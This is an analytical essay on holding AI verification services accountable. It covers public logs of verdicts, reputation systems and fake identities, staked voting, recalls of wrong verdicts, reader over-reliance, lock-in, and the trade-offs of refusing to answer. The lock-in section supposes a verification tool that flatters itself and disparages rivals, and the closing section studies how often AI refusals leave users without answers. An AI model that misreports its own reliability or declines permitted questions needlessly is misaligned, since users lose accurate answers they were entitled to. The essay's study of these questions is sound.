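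In July 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one that worked for any Google site. Somebody used that certificate to intercept the traffic of Gmail users, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month but did not tell the public. The fraud came to light in late August, after an Iranian user asked on a Google forum about a warning from Chrome, which carried its own record of Google's genuine certificates. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

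Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which they published as an open standard in 2013. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to public logs, which return signed receipts. Browsers such as Chrome now refuse certificates without these receipts. Anyone can search the logs, so a bank can look for certificates in its name that it never ordered.

The log's operator must not be able to rewrite it. The operator computes a hash of every entry, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing any old entry would change the root. With about 20 hashes, the operator can prove that a certificate is among a million entries, and a similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's in the same order. An operator could still keep two logs and show them to different people, so users have to compare the roots they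 receive.

In September 2015, Google found certificates in the log for its own domain that it had never requested. Employees of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued them as tests. Symantec turned out to have issued thousands of improper test certificates, and after further lapses browsers stopped trusting its certificates altogether. The log did not stop Symantec from issuing improper certificates, but it made them visible to Google, which had a reason to object.

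### What a log of verdicts would reveal

A verification service could submit its record of each verdict to a similar log, with a hash in place of anything secret, such as the model or the instructions. The operator could then no longer secretly change an old verdict or deny having given it. Outsiders could see when the service changed versions and compare the verdicts before and after. If the log covered everyone's answers, a journalist could check whether the service gave people in two countries different answers.

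A public log of verdicts would not show whether any verdict was true. A bank can recognise a false website certificate because it knows which ones it ordered, but most claims have no owner who can check verdicts in this way. A company or politician can watch for verdicts about themselves, but they have an interest in the answer, and no one watches for verdicts about the healing powers of an herb. A model's hash also does not prove that the operator used that model, or reveal a bias that the model learned in training.

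Privacy is a further obstacle, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses and their neighbours. The operator could publish only a hash of each private exchange and give the original to the user, who could later prove what the service had answered. The operator would have to add a random number to each exchange before hashing it, or anyone could guess a common question and answer and check whether the hash matched. Publishing only hashes protects individuals but hides most of what outsiders could learn, so a service would probably need a full public log for widely shared claims and a log of hashes for the rest.

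Certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs because browsers reject certificates that aren't logged. No one has that power over chatbots, but a large buyer of verdicts, such as a phone maker, newsroom or government department, could refuse any that aren't logged. Without such a buyer, an operator has little reason to reveal when it changes a verdict.

### Webs of trust and fake identities

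Certificates depend on companies that vouch for strangers. Phil Zimmermann wanted to do without such companies, so users of PGP, the encryption program he released in 1991, vouch for one another. If Ana has checked that a key belongs to Ben, she signs it, and people who trust Ana's judgement can accept Ben's key. GnuPG, a free program, works the same way. By default, it accepts a key signed by one fully trusted person or three partly trusted ones, as long as the chain of signatures from the user to the key is at most five steps long.

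The web of trust has no central authority to capture, but it requires a lot of effort from its users, and it never spread far beyond specialists. It also let anyone add a signature to anyone's key. In 2019, vandals attached tens of thousands of worthless signatures to the keys of two well-known developers on public servers, and GnuPG broke when it tried to import them. Its maintainers kept the software usable by making it ignore other people's signatures from those servers by default, but this gave up much of the web of trust.

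A signature also says only that a key belongs to Ben, and nothing about whether Ben is reliable. Reputation systems try to measure reliability from experience. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, starts from each member's record of good and bad downloads from others. Each member divides one unit of trust among the members who served them well. A member's overall score then depends on how much trust they receive and on the scores of those who give it:

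new score of j = (1 − a) × Σᵢ (score of i × share of i's trust given to j) + a × pⱼ

The calculation repeats until the scores settle. The term pⱼ reserves a fraction *a* of all trust for a few members the founders chose in advance.

Without that term, fake identities can take over completely. Suppose honest members give 2% of their trust to a ring of fake accounts that behaved well for a while, and the fakes give all of theirs to one another. Each round moves a little more trust into the ring and none comes out, so eventually the fakes hold all of it. If founders reserve 10% for honest members, the fakes' total settles at

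0.9 × 0.02 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 15%.

Creating a million more fake accounts would gain the attacker nothing unless honest members trusted them, because the protection comes entirely from the chosen members.

Two results suggest that somebody has to be the starting point of trust. John Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that, under realistic conditions, a network without a central authority to vouch for identities cannot stop one person from posing as many. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no useful reputation system can resist fakes if it treats all members alike. A public verification service could let each user choose their own starting points, but users would then get different scores, and those who started with a propagandist would see his friends rated as trustworthy. If the founders choose for everyone, they hold the kind of power that a few administrators held on the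 Croatian Wikipedia.

Requiring a phone number, as X does of its AI note writers, makes fake accounts more expensive to create but doesn't prevent them. Their behaviour used to reveal many of them, because one person could not write convincingly as a thousand different people. Language models can, which weakens any scheme that recognises people by how they write.

### The Ukraine minerals vote

Weighting votes by how many tokens a person has staked also makes fake identities pointless, because splitting the tokens among a hundred accounts gains nothing. UMA, a system for settling questions of fact, weights votes this way. Somebody proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. If nobody disputes the answer within a set time, it stands. If a dispute persists, holders of UMA's token vote in secret, and those in the minority lose a small part of their stake to the majority. The designers assume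 that people who can't confer will each vote for the truth, since it is the answer they most expect others to choose.

Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, uses UMA to settle disputed bets. In March 2025, one of its markets was on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's minerals deal before April. No agreement had been signed, but UMA's voters settled the market as "yes", and people who had correctly bet "no" lost their money. The market's trading volume was about $7 million. Ukraine and the United States signed a deal on 30 April, a month after the market's deadline.

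Users accused one large holder of forcing the result by casting about five million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the vote. Others denied that this was an attack. They said the large holders were the regulars who vote in every dispute, and had settled the question too early because they wanted their rewards and feared a penalty for ending up in the minority. Polymarket called the outcome unexpected but refused refunds, saying the market had not malfunctioned.

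Either version is damaging. Someone with a quarter of the votes needs only a third of the remainder to win. And once small holders expect the large ones to vote "yes", the penalty meant to encourage truthful voting pushes them to vote "yes" too, whatever they believe. UMA has since allowed only a list of experienced users to propose answers on Polymarket, which reduces bad proposals but doesn't change how votes are distributed.

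Staked voting can be safe only if buying enough votes costs more than a false answer is worth. On a betting site, people can at least estimate that value from the bets. A false verdict about a candidate on the eve of an election could be worth far more to somebody than any stake volunteers would put up. The method therefore suits small, precise questions with a clear deadline, though it went wrong even on the minerals question, which was small and precise.

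### The argument for human intermediaries

In each of these cases the procedure failed and people outside it noticed. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper, uses this to make a general argument against making AI the authority that decides which information the public may see. The argument starts with a circularity problem. A system's designers can't know that it has flagged real misinformation unless they know its method is reliable, and they can't know that without already knowing that what it flagged was misinformation.

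Deferring to expert consensus may only partly solve the designers' problem. The paper argues that the most firmly established scientific facts, such as that the Sun is a star, are too few and too remote from politics to test a system that rules on political claims. Looser forms of consensus cover more claims, but experts sometimes agree for practical reasons, and a majority can be wrong.

The alternative relies on knowledge intermediaries, such as journalists, campaigners and podcasters, who carry information from experts to the public. Experts can trust a finding because they understand the methods behind it. Laypeople need other grounds for trust, and an intermediary who knows their worries and explains things in terms they understand can supply them. Because any single intermediary may be wrong, the paper proposes that the public trust the contest among them, in which rivals look for each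 other's mistakes. It would treat AI as one more participant that the others can challenge.

The paper itself raises the symmetry problem, the objection that a bad intermediary can imitate whatever a good one does to win trust. It concedes that there is typically no neutral test to tell them apart, and argues that pretending to have one would be worse. This concedes too much, because repeatedly getting vote counts or the dates of laws wrong is evidence that an intermediary is unreliable. Checking such facts provides a neutral test, though only for part of what people argue about.

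The paper also offers no data for its central assumption, that specialisation tends to produce generally good intermediaries. Partisan outlets specialise as well, and they prosper by telling audiences what they like to hear. The paper is mainly concerned with censorship, and a service that publishes a verdict silences nobody. Its argument applies more narrowly to verification services. If a service takes the readers and income of the people who would have challenged it, those challenges end without any censorship. Grok's possible effect on Community Notes is a small example of how that could begin.

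*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes holding AI systems to a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system should have known were likely to be false. Institutions would evaluate systems before release and rule on complaints afterwards. The paper warns that political interests could capture an evaluator and use a standard of truthfulness for censorship and propaganda. Having many evaluators limits the damage if one is captured.

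How much protection several verification bodies provide depends on the rule for combining their decisions. If five bodies each have an independent 10% chance of being captured, interested parties have less than a 1% chance of controlling a majority but a 41% chance of controlling at least one. If a service needs approval from most of the bodies, the public is well protected. If any one body can ban a service, or if an operator can choose which body certifies it, the relevant figure is 41%. Letting operators choose their certifier allowed banks to shop for credit ratings and DigiNotar to endanger Google's users. One government that funds or appoints all five bodies can capture them together, so they need different funders and should preferably be in different countries.

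### When everyone has asked the same AI

Bridging, voting and contests among intermediaries all assume that people bring some evidence of their own. If a million raters on both sides of politics ask the same chatbot before they rate, their agreement may reflect only the chatbot's opinion.

Bridging algorithms treat agreement among people who usually disagree as a sign of quality, so they are especially vulnerable when many raters rely on the same AI. Suppose a note is false but favors the right, and 70% of raters on the right and 20% on the left would find it helpful. The algorithm would hold the note back because of that gap. Now suppose 60% of raters on each side follow an AI that wrongly endorses the note, while the rest judge as before. Approval rises to 88% on the right and 68% on the left. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 20, which the algorithm counts as evidence that the note is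 good.

Some of this dependence is already visible. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of the notes written by people linked to Grok. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that an AI bot wrote the mistaken No Kings note, so what looked like a human check on Grok's error came from another AI. In Wack and Warren's data, more than half of the posts with a note got their first one only after somebody had asked Grok, and Grok's answer was usually there for the note writer to read. This evidence doesn't show how many contributors took their view from an AI. The links set a minimum, since people rarely cite a chatbot they only consulted.

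The most direct evidence is Spiro's test of whether the models' biases had spread to human forecasters. It used 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. For each one, Spiro compared the crowd's forecast just before that month with its forecast from February 2023 onwards, and checked whether the forecast had moved towards language models' answer.

The crowd's forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' answers. Some of this movement could have happened without the models' influence, because forecasts move towards the truth as news comes in and the models' answers are also related to the truth. After allowing for this, Spiro estimated that the crowd had closed 2.3% of the gap between its earlier forecast and the models' answer, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. The test was weak, but it makes a large effect unlikely, because the figure would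 have been near 100% if forecasters had simply adopted the models' answers. The crowd's forecasts also did not become more alike from question to question.

This result offers limited reassurance, partly because of its timing. The second forecast dates from about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people regularly used it. The three models that supplied the "AI answers" did not exist yet, so the study tested for the influence of models that nobody could have consulted. Metaculus users are also practised forecasters, and the site combines their forecasts by taking the median, which barely moves if a minority copies a chatbot. The study is decent evidence that skilled people with a reason to be right did not defer to AI in early 2023, but almost no evidence about ordinary users in 2026.

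To investigate where shared errors come from, Spiro also measured how far the models and the crowd overestimated the chance of events in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT, their overestimates were closely correlated (0.87). For example, both overestimated technology questions by about 25 percentage points. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing, and that the danger is that they confirm mistakes people already make. After its release, the correlation fell to −0.28, the opposite of what one would expect if people were copying the models. But each correlation is based on only five points, some resting on as few as six or eight questions, and chance could easily produce a change this large.

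The suggestion still matters because it describes a failure that counting participants would not reveal. If the AI shares the crowd's bias, a person who asks it for a second opinion hears their own opinion repeated by what sounds like a neutral source. Consulting several models helps little. By the formula for the effective number of votes, Spiro's three models were equivalent to about 1.2 votes.

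People can consult an AI and still keep their independence if they record their own judgment first. A service that relies on human raters could ask for a rating, show any AI answer, then let raters revise and record both ratings. The first ratings would show how far raters agreed independently, and the changes would measure how far they defer to the AI. The service could also include old claims that a popular chatbot is known to get wrong and count how many raters repeat its mistake. Raters can still open a chatbot before they answer, so a service that needs to be sure of their independence has to pay some people to work from documents, telephone calls and visits, as fact-checkers did before chatbots existed.

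## Limiting the damage when the service is wrong

Even a service with independent raters, several models and outside auditors will sometimes give many people the wrong verdict. The harm depends on how far the error spreads before someone stops it and how much of the damage a correction can undo.

### From 3,000 wrong verdicts to 42,000

Suppose a service gives 200,000 verdicts a day and has a fault that affects one topic, such as the side effects of a group of medicines. If 3% of its verdicts touch on that topic and half of those are wrong, it gives

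200,000 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 3,000 wrong verdicts a day.

An operator that discovers the fault after 14 days has 42,000 wrong verdicts to correct. One that discovers it after two days has 6,000.

The errors also reach people who never asked. If users post one verdict in ten publicly and 40 people read each post, the average verdict reaches five people, including the user who asked, and the 42,000 wrong ones reach 210,000. Say the operator then sends recall notices that reach 90% of the users who asked and 30% of the people who read a post. Even that very good result would leave about 122,000 people with the wrong verdict. If the operator had found the fault after two days and told nobody, only 30,000 people would have seen a wrong verdict. An operator with limited money should therefore pay for fast fault detection before an elaborate recall system.

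Even two days is too slow for a viral rumour. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) examined 237,677 posts on X that had attracted Community Notes. Posts that eventually displayed a note received, on average, half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours, but the median note took 18.1 hours to appear. A displayed note cut further reposts by 62% on average. The reduction was 68% for notes that appeared four to eight hours after the post and 46% for those that took 20 to 24 hours. The study compared these posts with similar ones that had no visible note, so unnoticed differences between them may explain part of the effect.

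### Appeals and a record of who received what

Appeals from users can be the quickest way to detect a fault. If one in 500 people who receive a wrong verdict appeals, the fault in the example produces six appeals on the first day. On a topic that normally gets one appeal a day, six or more would arrive by chance on fewer than one day in a thousand. The operator can notice the increase only if it counts appeals by topic.

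Anyone should be able to appeal, including the people a claim is about, and a human should decide the appeal without relying on the model that gave the verdict. Appeals about health or voting need an answer within hours. The decision should depend on the evidence, not the number of complaints, because organised groups can complain in bulk. A Telegram channel appears to have got an accurate Community Note taken down by asking its followers to rate the note unhelpful.

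To correct a verdict, the operator also has to reach the people who received it. The version records that help to trace drift don't identify these people, and adding that information would create a privacy problem, since the operator would hold a list of who asked about which illness. One solution is to give every verdict a number and store it on the user's own device. The operator publishes a list of recalled numbers, and the app checks the list and alerts the user to any match. Companies that reuse the verdicts don't have this app, so their contracts should require them to check the list and pass corrections on to their own users.

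The service has to keep its records long enough to notify readers when an error is found late. The false Seigenthaler biography stayed on Wikipedia for 132 days. If a similar error went uncorrected for that long, a service that deleted its records after 30 days could not notify most of the people who had read it.

The operator must then work out which verdicts to recall. In the example, the service gave 84,000 verdicts on the faulty topic over 14 days, and half of them were right. Checking each one by hand would take far too long, but many concern the same claim. If they cover 2,000 different claims, 20 people who each check ten a day would finish in ten working days, and they could start with the claims people asked about most often.

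### Recall notices on X and in science

X already sends something close to a recall notice. It notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to a post that later receives a Community Note, once the note has been visible for 24 hours, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you* (2026). It does not notify people who only read the post. In July 2026 Musk announced that people who had interacted with the post would get a direct message, which is harder to overlook. The 24-hour wait avoids alerts about notes that soon disappear, but it delays an already late correction by another day.

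Science has a much longer record of recalls. When a journal retracts a paper, it declares the findings unreliable but usually leaves the paper online with a notice. *Self-correction in science* (Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl, 2022) compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with a similar number of others. The retracted papers went from about five citations a year to two, while the others went from four to five. Retraction clearly had an effect there, but people kept using the papers.

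A newer study found that citations of clinical trials with a retraction or warning rose and fell in much the same way as citations of trials without one, according to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*. The researchers were not surprised, because the notices had come years after publication. The two studies covered different papers and counted warnings differently, so they don't necessarily conflict, but the newer one suggests that a correction can come too late to matter.

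Most citations of retracted papers don't mention the retraction. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction, and found that only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Publicity seems to help. After the journal fully withdrew Andrew Wakefield's notorious paper linking a vaccine to autism, 72% of citations acknowledged the retraction, but most faulty verdicts will never become that famous.

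The error can also persist without any link to its source. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study of 161 articles that cited papers that had drawn on a retracted one. Of these articles, 23 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. A search for citations of that paper would have missed them, just as a search for a service's name would miss a newspaper article whose writer had consulted the service without naming it.

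Two trials tested whether telling people directly works better. In one, *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly chose about half of nearly 16,000 retracted articles and emailed the authors who had cited them, delivering 246,749 emails. A year later, the rate of new citations did not differ significantly between the two groups of articles. Of the 15,667 authors who answered a question in the email, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions it listed.

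This result is less discouraging than it looks, because the trial emailed people who had already cited the articles but counted new citations by anyone. Most future citers presumably never got an email. The trial is good evidence that notifying past users does not protect new ones, but weak evidence about whether the recipients changed their minds.

The other trial looked at what recipients did, and its result is worse. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues found 88 medical reviews and guidelines that relied on retracted trials. They judged that removing the trials would probably change the findings of 45, in most cases substantially. They contacted authors, and sometimes editors, about 86 of these publications, sending up to three emails. Half replied, but a year later only nine publications had been corrected. Writing to more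 authors brought more replies but no more corrections. They recommend marking the affected publications until their authors resolve the problem.

A verification service can likewise attach the correction to the verdict itself, wherever people can still see it, as well as sending notices. This also helps other AI systems. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimates that one collection of scientific papers used for training contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that nothing in the collection mentions the retraction for 79% of them. Gracia also showed five models the original and corrected wording of passages from European Union law. Without labels, the models picked the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each passage had a date and a label showing which was the correction, the four larger models picked the corrected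 version at least 99% of the time.

The labels made the task easy, an AI model did almost all of the checking in the study, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool. But the practical conclusion is modest and easy to follow. An operator should publish each correction with its date, the old verdict and the new one, in a form that other services can read automatically.

### Suspending one topic

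The operator can stop giving verdicts on the affected topic to keep a fault from spreading, even before finding the cause. In the example, this prevents 3,000 wrong verdicts a day but also withholds 3,000 right ones.

The decision is harder when the alarm may be false. If there is a one-in-three chance that the fault is real, and otherwise all 6,000 daily verdicts are right, suspending the topic prevents 1,000 wrong verdicts a day on average and withholds 5,000 right ones. Suspension is then worthwhile if a wrong verdict does more than five times as much harm as a missing one. That is plausible for drug doses but unlikely for football transfers, so the operator should decide in advance which topics get a lower threshold for suspension. It should also publish every suspension, because an owner could otherwise use the power to silence the service about one of their own companies.

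While the AI is suspended, users still need a way to check claims. A fallback might show published fact-checks, official pages and the phone number of a poison centre or election office, all chosen by people and stored where the service can display them without the model. A small team could also answer the most common questions by hand. The operator should occasionally switch the AI off to test the fallback, because faults are otherwise likely to go unnoticed until a real suspension.

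Human fact-checks can't fully replace a faulty AI verification service. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) found that fact-checkers covered fewer than half of the prominent false stories in an American election campaign. The median fact-check came four days after a story first appeared, and fact-checks made up less than 1.2% of the conversation about the stories. Human fact-checks are therefore a more useful fallback for lasting questions, such as those about medicines or voting rules, than for new rumours.

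### Do readers catch a wrong verdict?

An error does less harm if readers doubt it. In Renault, Mosleh and Rand's experiment, AI verdicts made people's beliefs more accurate, but a reader who follows verdicts without question will also follow wrong ones. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the AI was always right about the factual claims, and the share of participants who agreed with it rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. Participants' beliefs also moved towards the extremes of the scale. People who become this sure of a wrong verdict will probably be harder to correct.

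*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna et al., 2024), an experiment with 2,159 Americans, found no overall benefit from AI verdicts. But ChatGPT 3.5 confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, called four false and was unsure about the other 13. Human fact-checks improved discernment by 18 percentage points, mainly by making people believe more of the true headlines. ChatGPT could hardly have done the same after confirming so few. The result reflects the weaknesses of an old model more than any general failure of AI fact-checking.

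Newer experiments test whether particular safeguards help. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each, along with an AI system's verdict on every claim. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. They used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones.

Stating the system's certainty as a number seemed to help. Participants used 62.6% of the verdicts in which the system reported high certainty and 46.5% of those in which it reported low certainty. Explaining in words why the system was uncertain made no significant difference, and some people found the explanation confusing. A certainty number protects readers only if it tends to be low when the verdict is wrong.

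Participants said they used the evidence more than any other information, including the explanations. Two source documents were available in the same window as each verdict, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources. But everyone in the experiment had access to the evidence, so the results can't show how many more wrong verdicts people would have accepted without it. The instructions also told participants to decide whether to rely on the AI, a question that someone scrolling through X may never consider.

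*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared how people checked AI answers against a document when they had the document alone, had the relevant passages picked out, or had an explanation written by an AI. The explanations made people rely on the AI more and catch fewer of its mistakes. The passages made people rely on it less, though people tended to become too suspicious of complex answers. For simple claims, this is a good reason to show the reader a few sentences from the source before any explanation of the verdict.

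Giving people ways to check is not enough by itself. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one checking tool, but many still relied too much on the chatbot. Some checked its answer by asking the same chatbot again. Opening more ordinary web pages was not associated with greater accuracy, apparently because the first answer had already shaped what participants thought.

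### Whether long use weakens people's own checking

If people stop practising, they may become worse at noticing wrong verdicts, and faults will then take longer to find. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested this over a month. In three sessions, 67 people judged news items that paired a headline with a picture, discussed them with an AI, and immediately afterwards judged new items alone. The AI raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. On the new items, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. The whole decline was in spotting fabricated items.

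Their accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill, because it was measured two weeks after they had last used the AI. It fell by 6.8 points over the month, which chance could explain. Rani and colleagues therefore suggest that the larger decline partly reflects tiredness or short-term dependence. The study also had no group that went without the AI, so harder items or boredom in the later sessions could have contributed. The study provides fairly good evidence that people did not learn to spot fakes from the AI, but much weaker evidence that they lost the ability they already had.

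Stronger evidence comes from other tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people, some of whom had an AI assistant for most of a short test. In the better controlled of two experiments on fractions, people who had used the assistant solved 71% of the final problems after it was taken away, compared with 77% for those who never had it. Among those who had used it, people who had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and people who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap between these two groups may partly reflect existing differences between them.

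The effect appeared after 10 to 15 minutes, and the experiments did not test whether it lasts or builds up. Solving fractions is also not much like checking a rumour. Evidence from professional work is uncertain too. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study in which doctors became worse at colonoscopies after continuous exposure to AI assistance, but Liu and colleagues include that study in evidence they call largely correlational. A verification service could reduce the risk with little extra work by letting users see the evidence and make their own guess before it shows the verdict. The operator could then also count how often users disagree with the verdict, which could reveal a fault sooner.

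### Trust lock-in and the freedom to leave

A service that often makes mistakes should lose its users to a better one, but trust lock-in prevents this. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* explains that lock-in arises because people adopt tools they trust, and widely used tools gain more trust. Someone with an agenda could exploit this by building a tool that only appears neutral. A less harmful but perhaps more likely route, according to the essay, is that a mediocre tool wins users before better ones exist, then praises itself and disparages its rivals because that is good for business.

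Early tools matter because they shape what people come to rely on. Forethought expects AI to do more of the work of building these tools, so that anyone who can pay for enough computing power will be able to make a strong one quickly. The hard part will then be getting people to trust the right one. Responsible organisations currently have some advantage in editorial judgement and expertise, but automation could erode it. Forethought therefore advises people who worry about lock-in to build early tools themselves, since someone will have the first-mover advantage anyway.

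The essay's main remedy is to let outsiders inspect how a tool works and measure how it behaves, so that an audit trail can settle disputes about which tools deserve trust. Organisations with good incentives but little money could publish evaluations, which cost less than building a rival service. The essay offers arguments but no data, and public criticism alone may not be enough, since it did not displace Moore's navigation manual until sailors could buy Bowditch's.

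Users also need to be able to switch services. An operator could let them export a history of each claim they asked about, with the verdict, its date and sources, and any later correction. A new service could recheck those claims and show the user where its verdicts differ. The old service would still tell the user when it recalls a verdict. The new service must check the imported verdicts rather than use them as evidence, because otherwise it would carry over the old service's mistakes.

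Portable histories would mostly help newsrooms, researchers and other heavy users. Most people who ask Grok about a post have little history to move. They use it because it is already there under the post, just as AI summaries are already there above search results. For them, a choice of services in the same place would probably do more to prevent lock-in than the ability to export their history.

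### The cost of declining to answer

Making it easier to leave a service also makes it easier to switch to a worse one that sounds more certain. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how 599 Americans reacted to right answers, false answers and refusals. Each person saw 18 questions on subjects such as health and law, with answers prepared in advance. Participants were most satisfied with right answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the right ones.

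Explaining refusals helped only when they were rare. When the AI refused two of the 18 questions, a short explanation, such as that it had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to rule out chance. Refusing some questions also did not make people think the AI's other answers were more accurate, so people may not trust a service more for being cautious.

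Participants could not switch to another AI, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would, and that number can determine whether declining to answer protects users. Suppose a service would be wrong on 50 of every 1,000 claims if it answered them all. If it declines the 150 hardest, which would have accounted for 30 of those mistakes, it gives only 20 wrong verdicts. But if users take all 150 to a rival that always answers and is wrong on 30% of them, they get another 45, for a total of 65. In this example, declining protects users only if they take fewer than two-thirds of the unanswered claims to the rival.

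If a service notifies people of every small correction, they will learn to ignore the important ones. It should therefore send direct messages only about errors that could affect someone's health, money or vote, and list the rest publicly.

An operator that abstains whenever its models disagree could easily refuse more often than users will tolerate. Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 68% of questions, while in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, explanations had already lost most of their benefit when the AI refused 22% of the time. For low-risk claims, the service could instead give a tentative verdict and show the conflicting evidence beside it. Some readers may still take this as support for a false claim. In the headline experiment, belief in false headlines rose by nine percentage points when ChatGPT was unsure about them, although this result rests on only two headlines.
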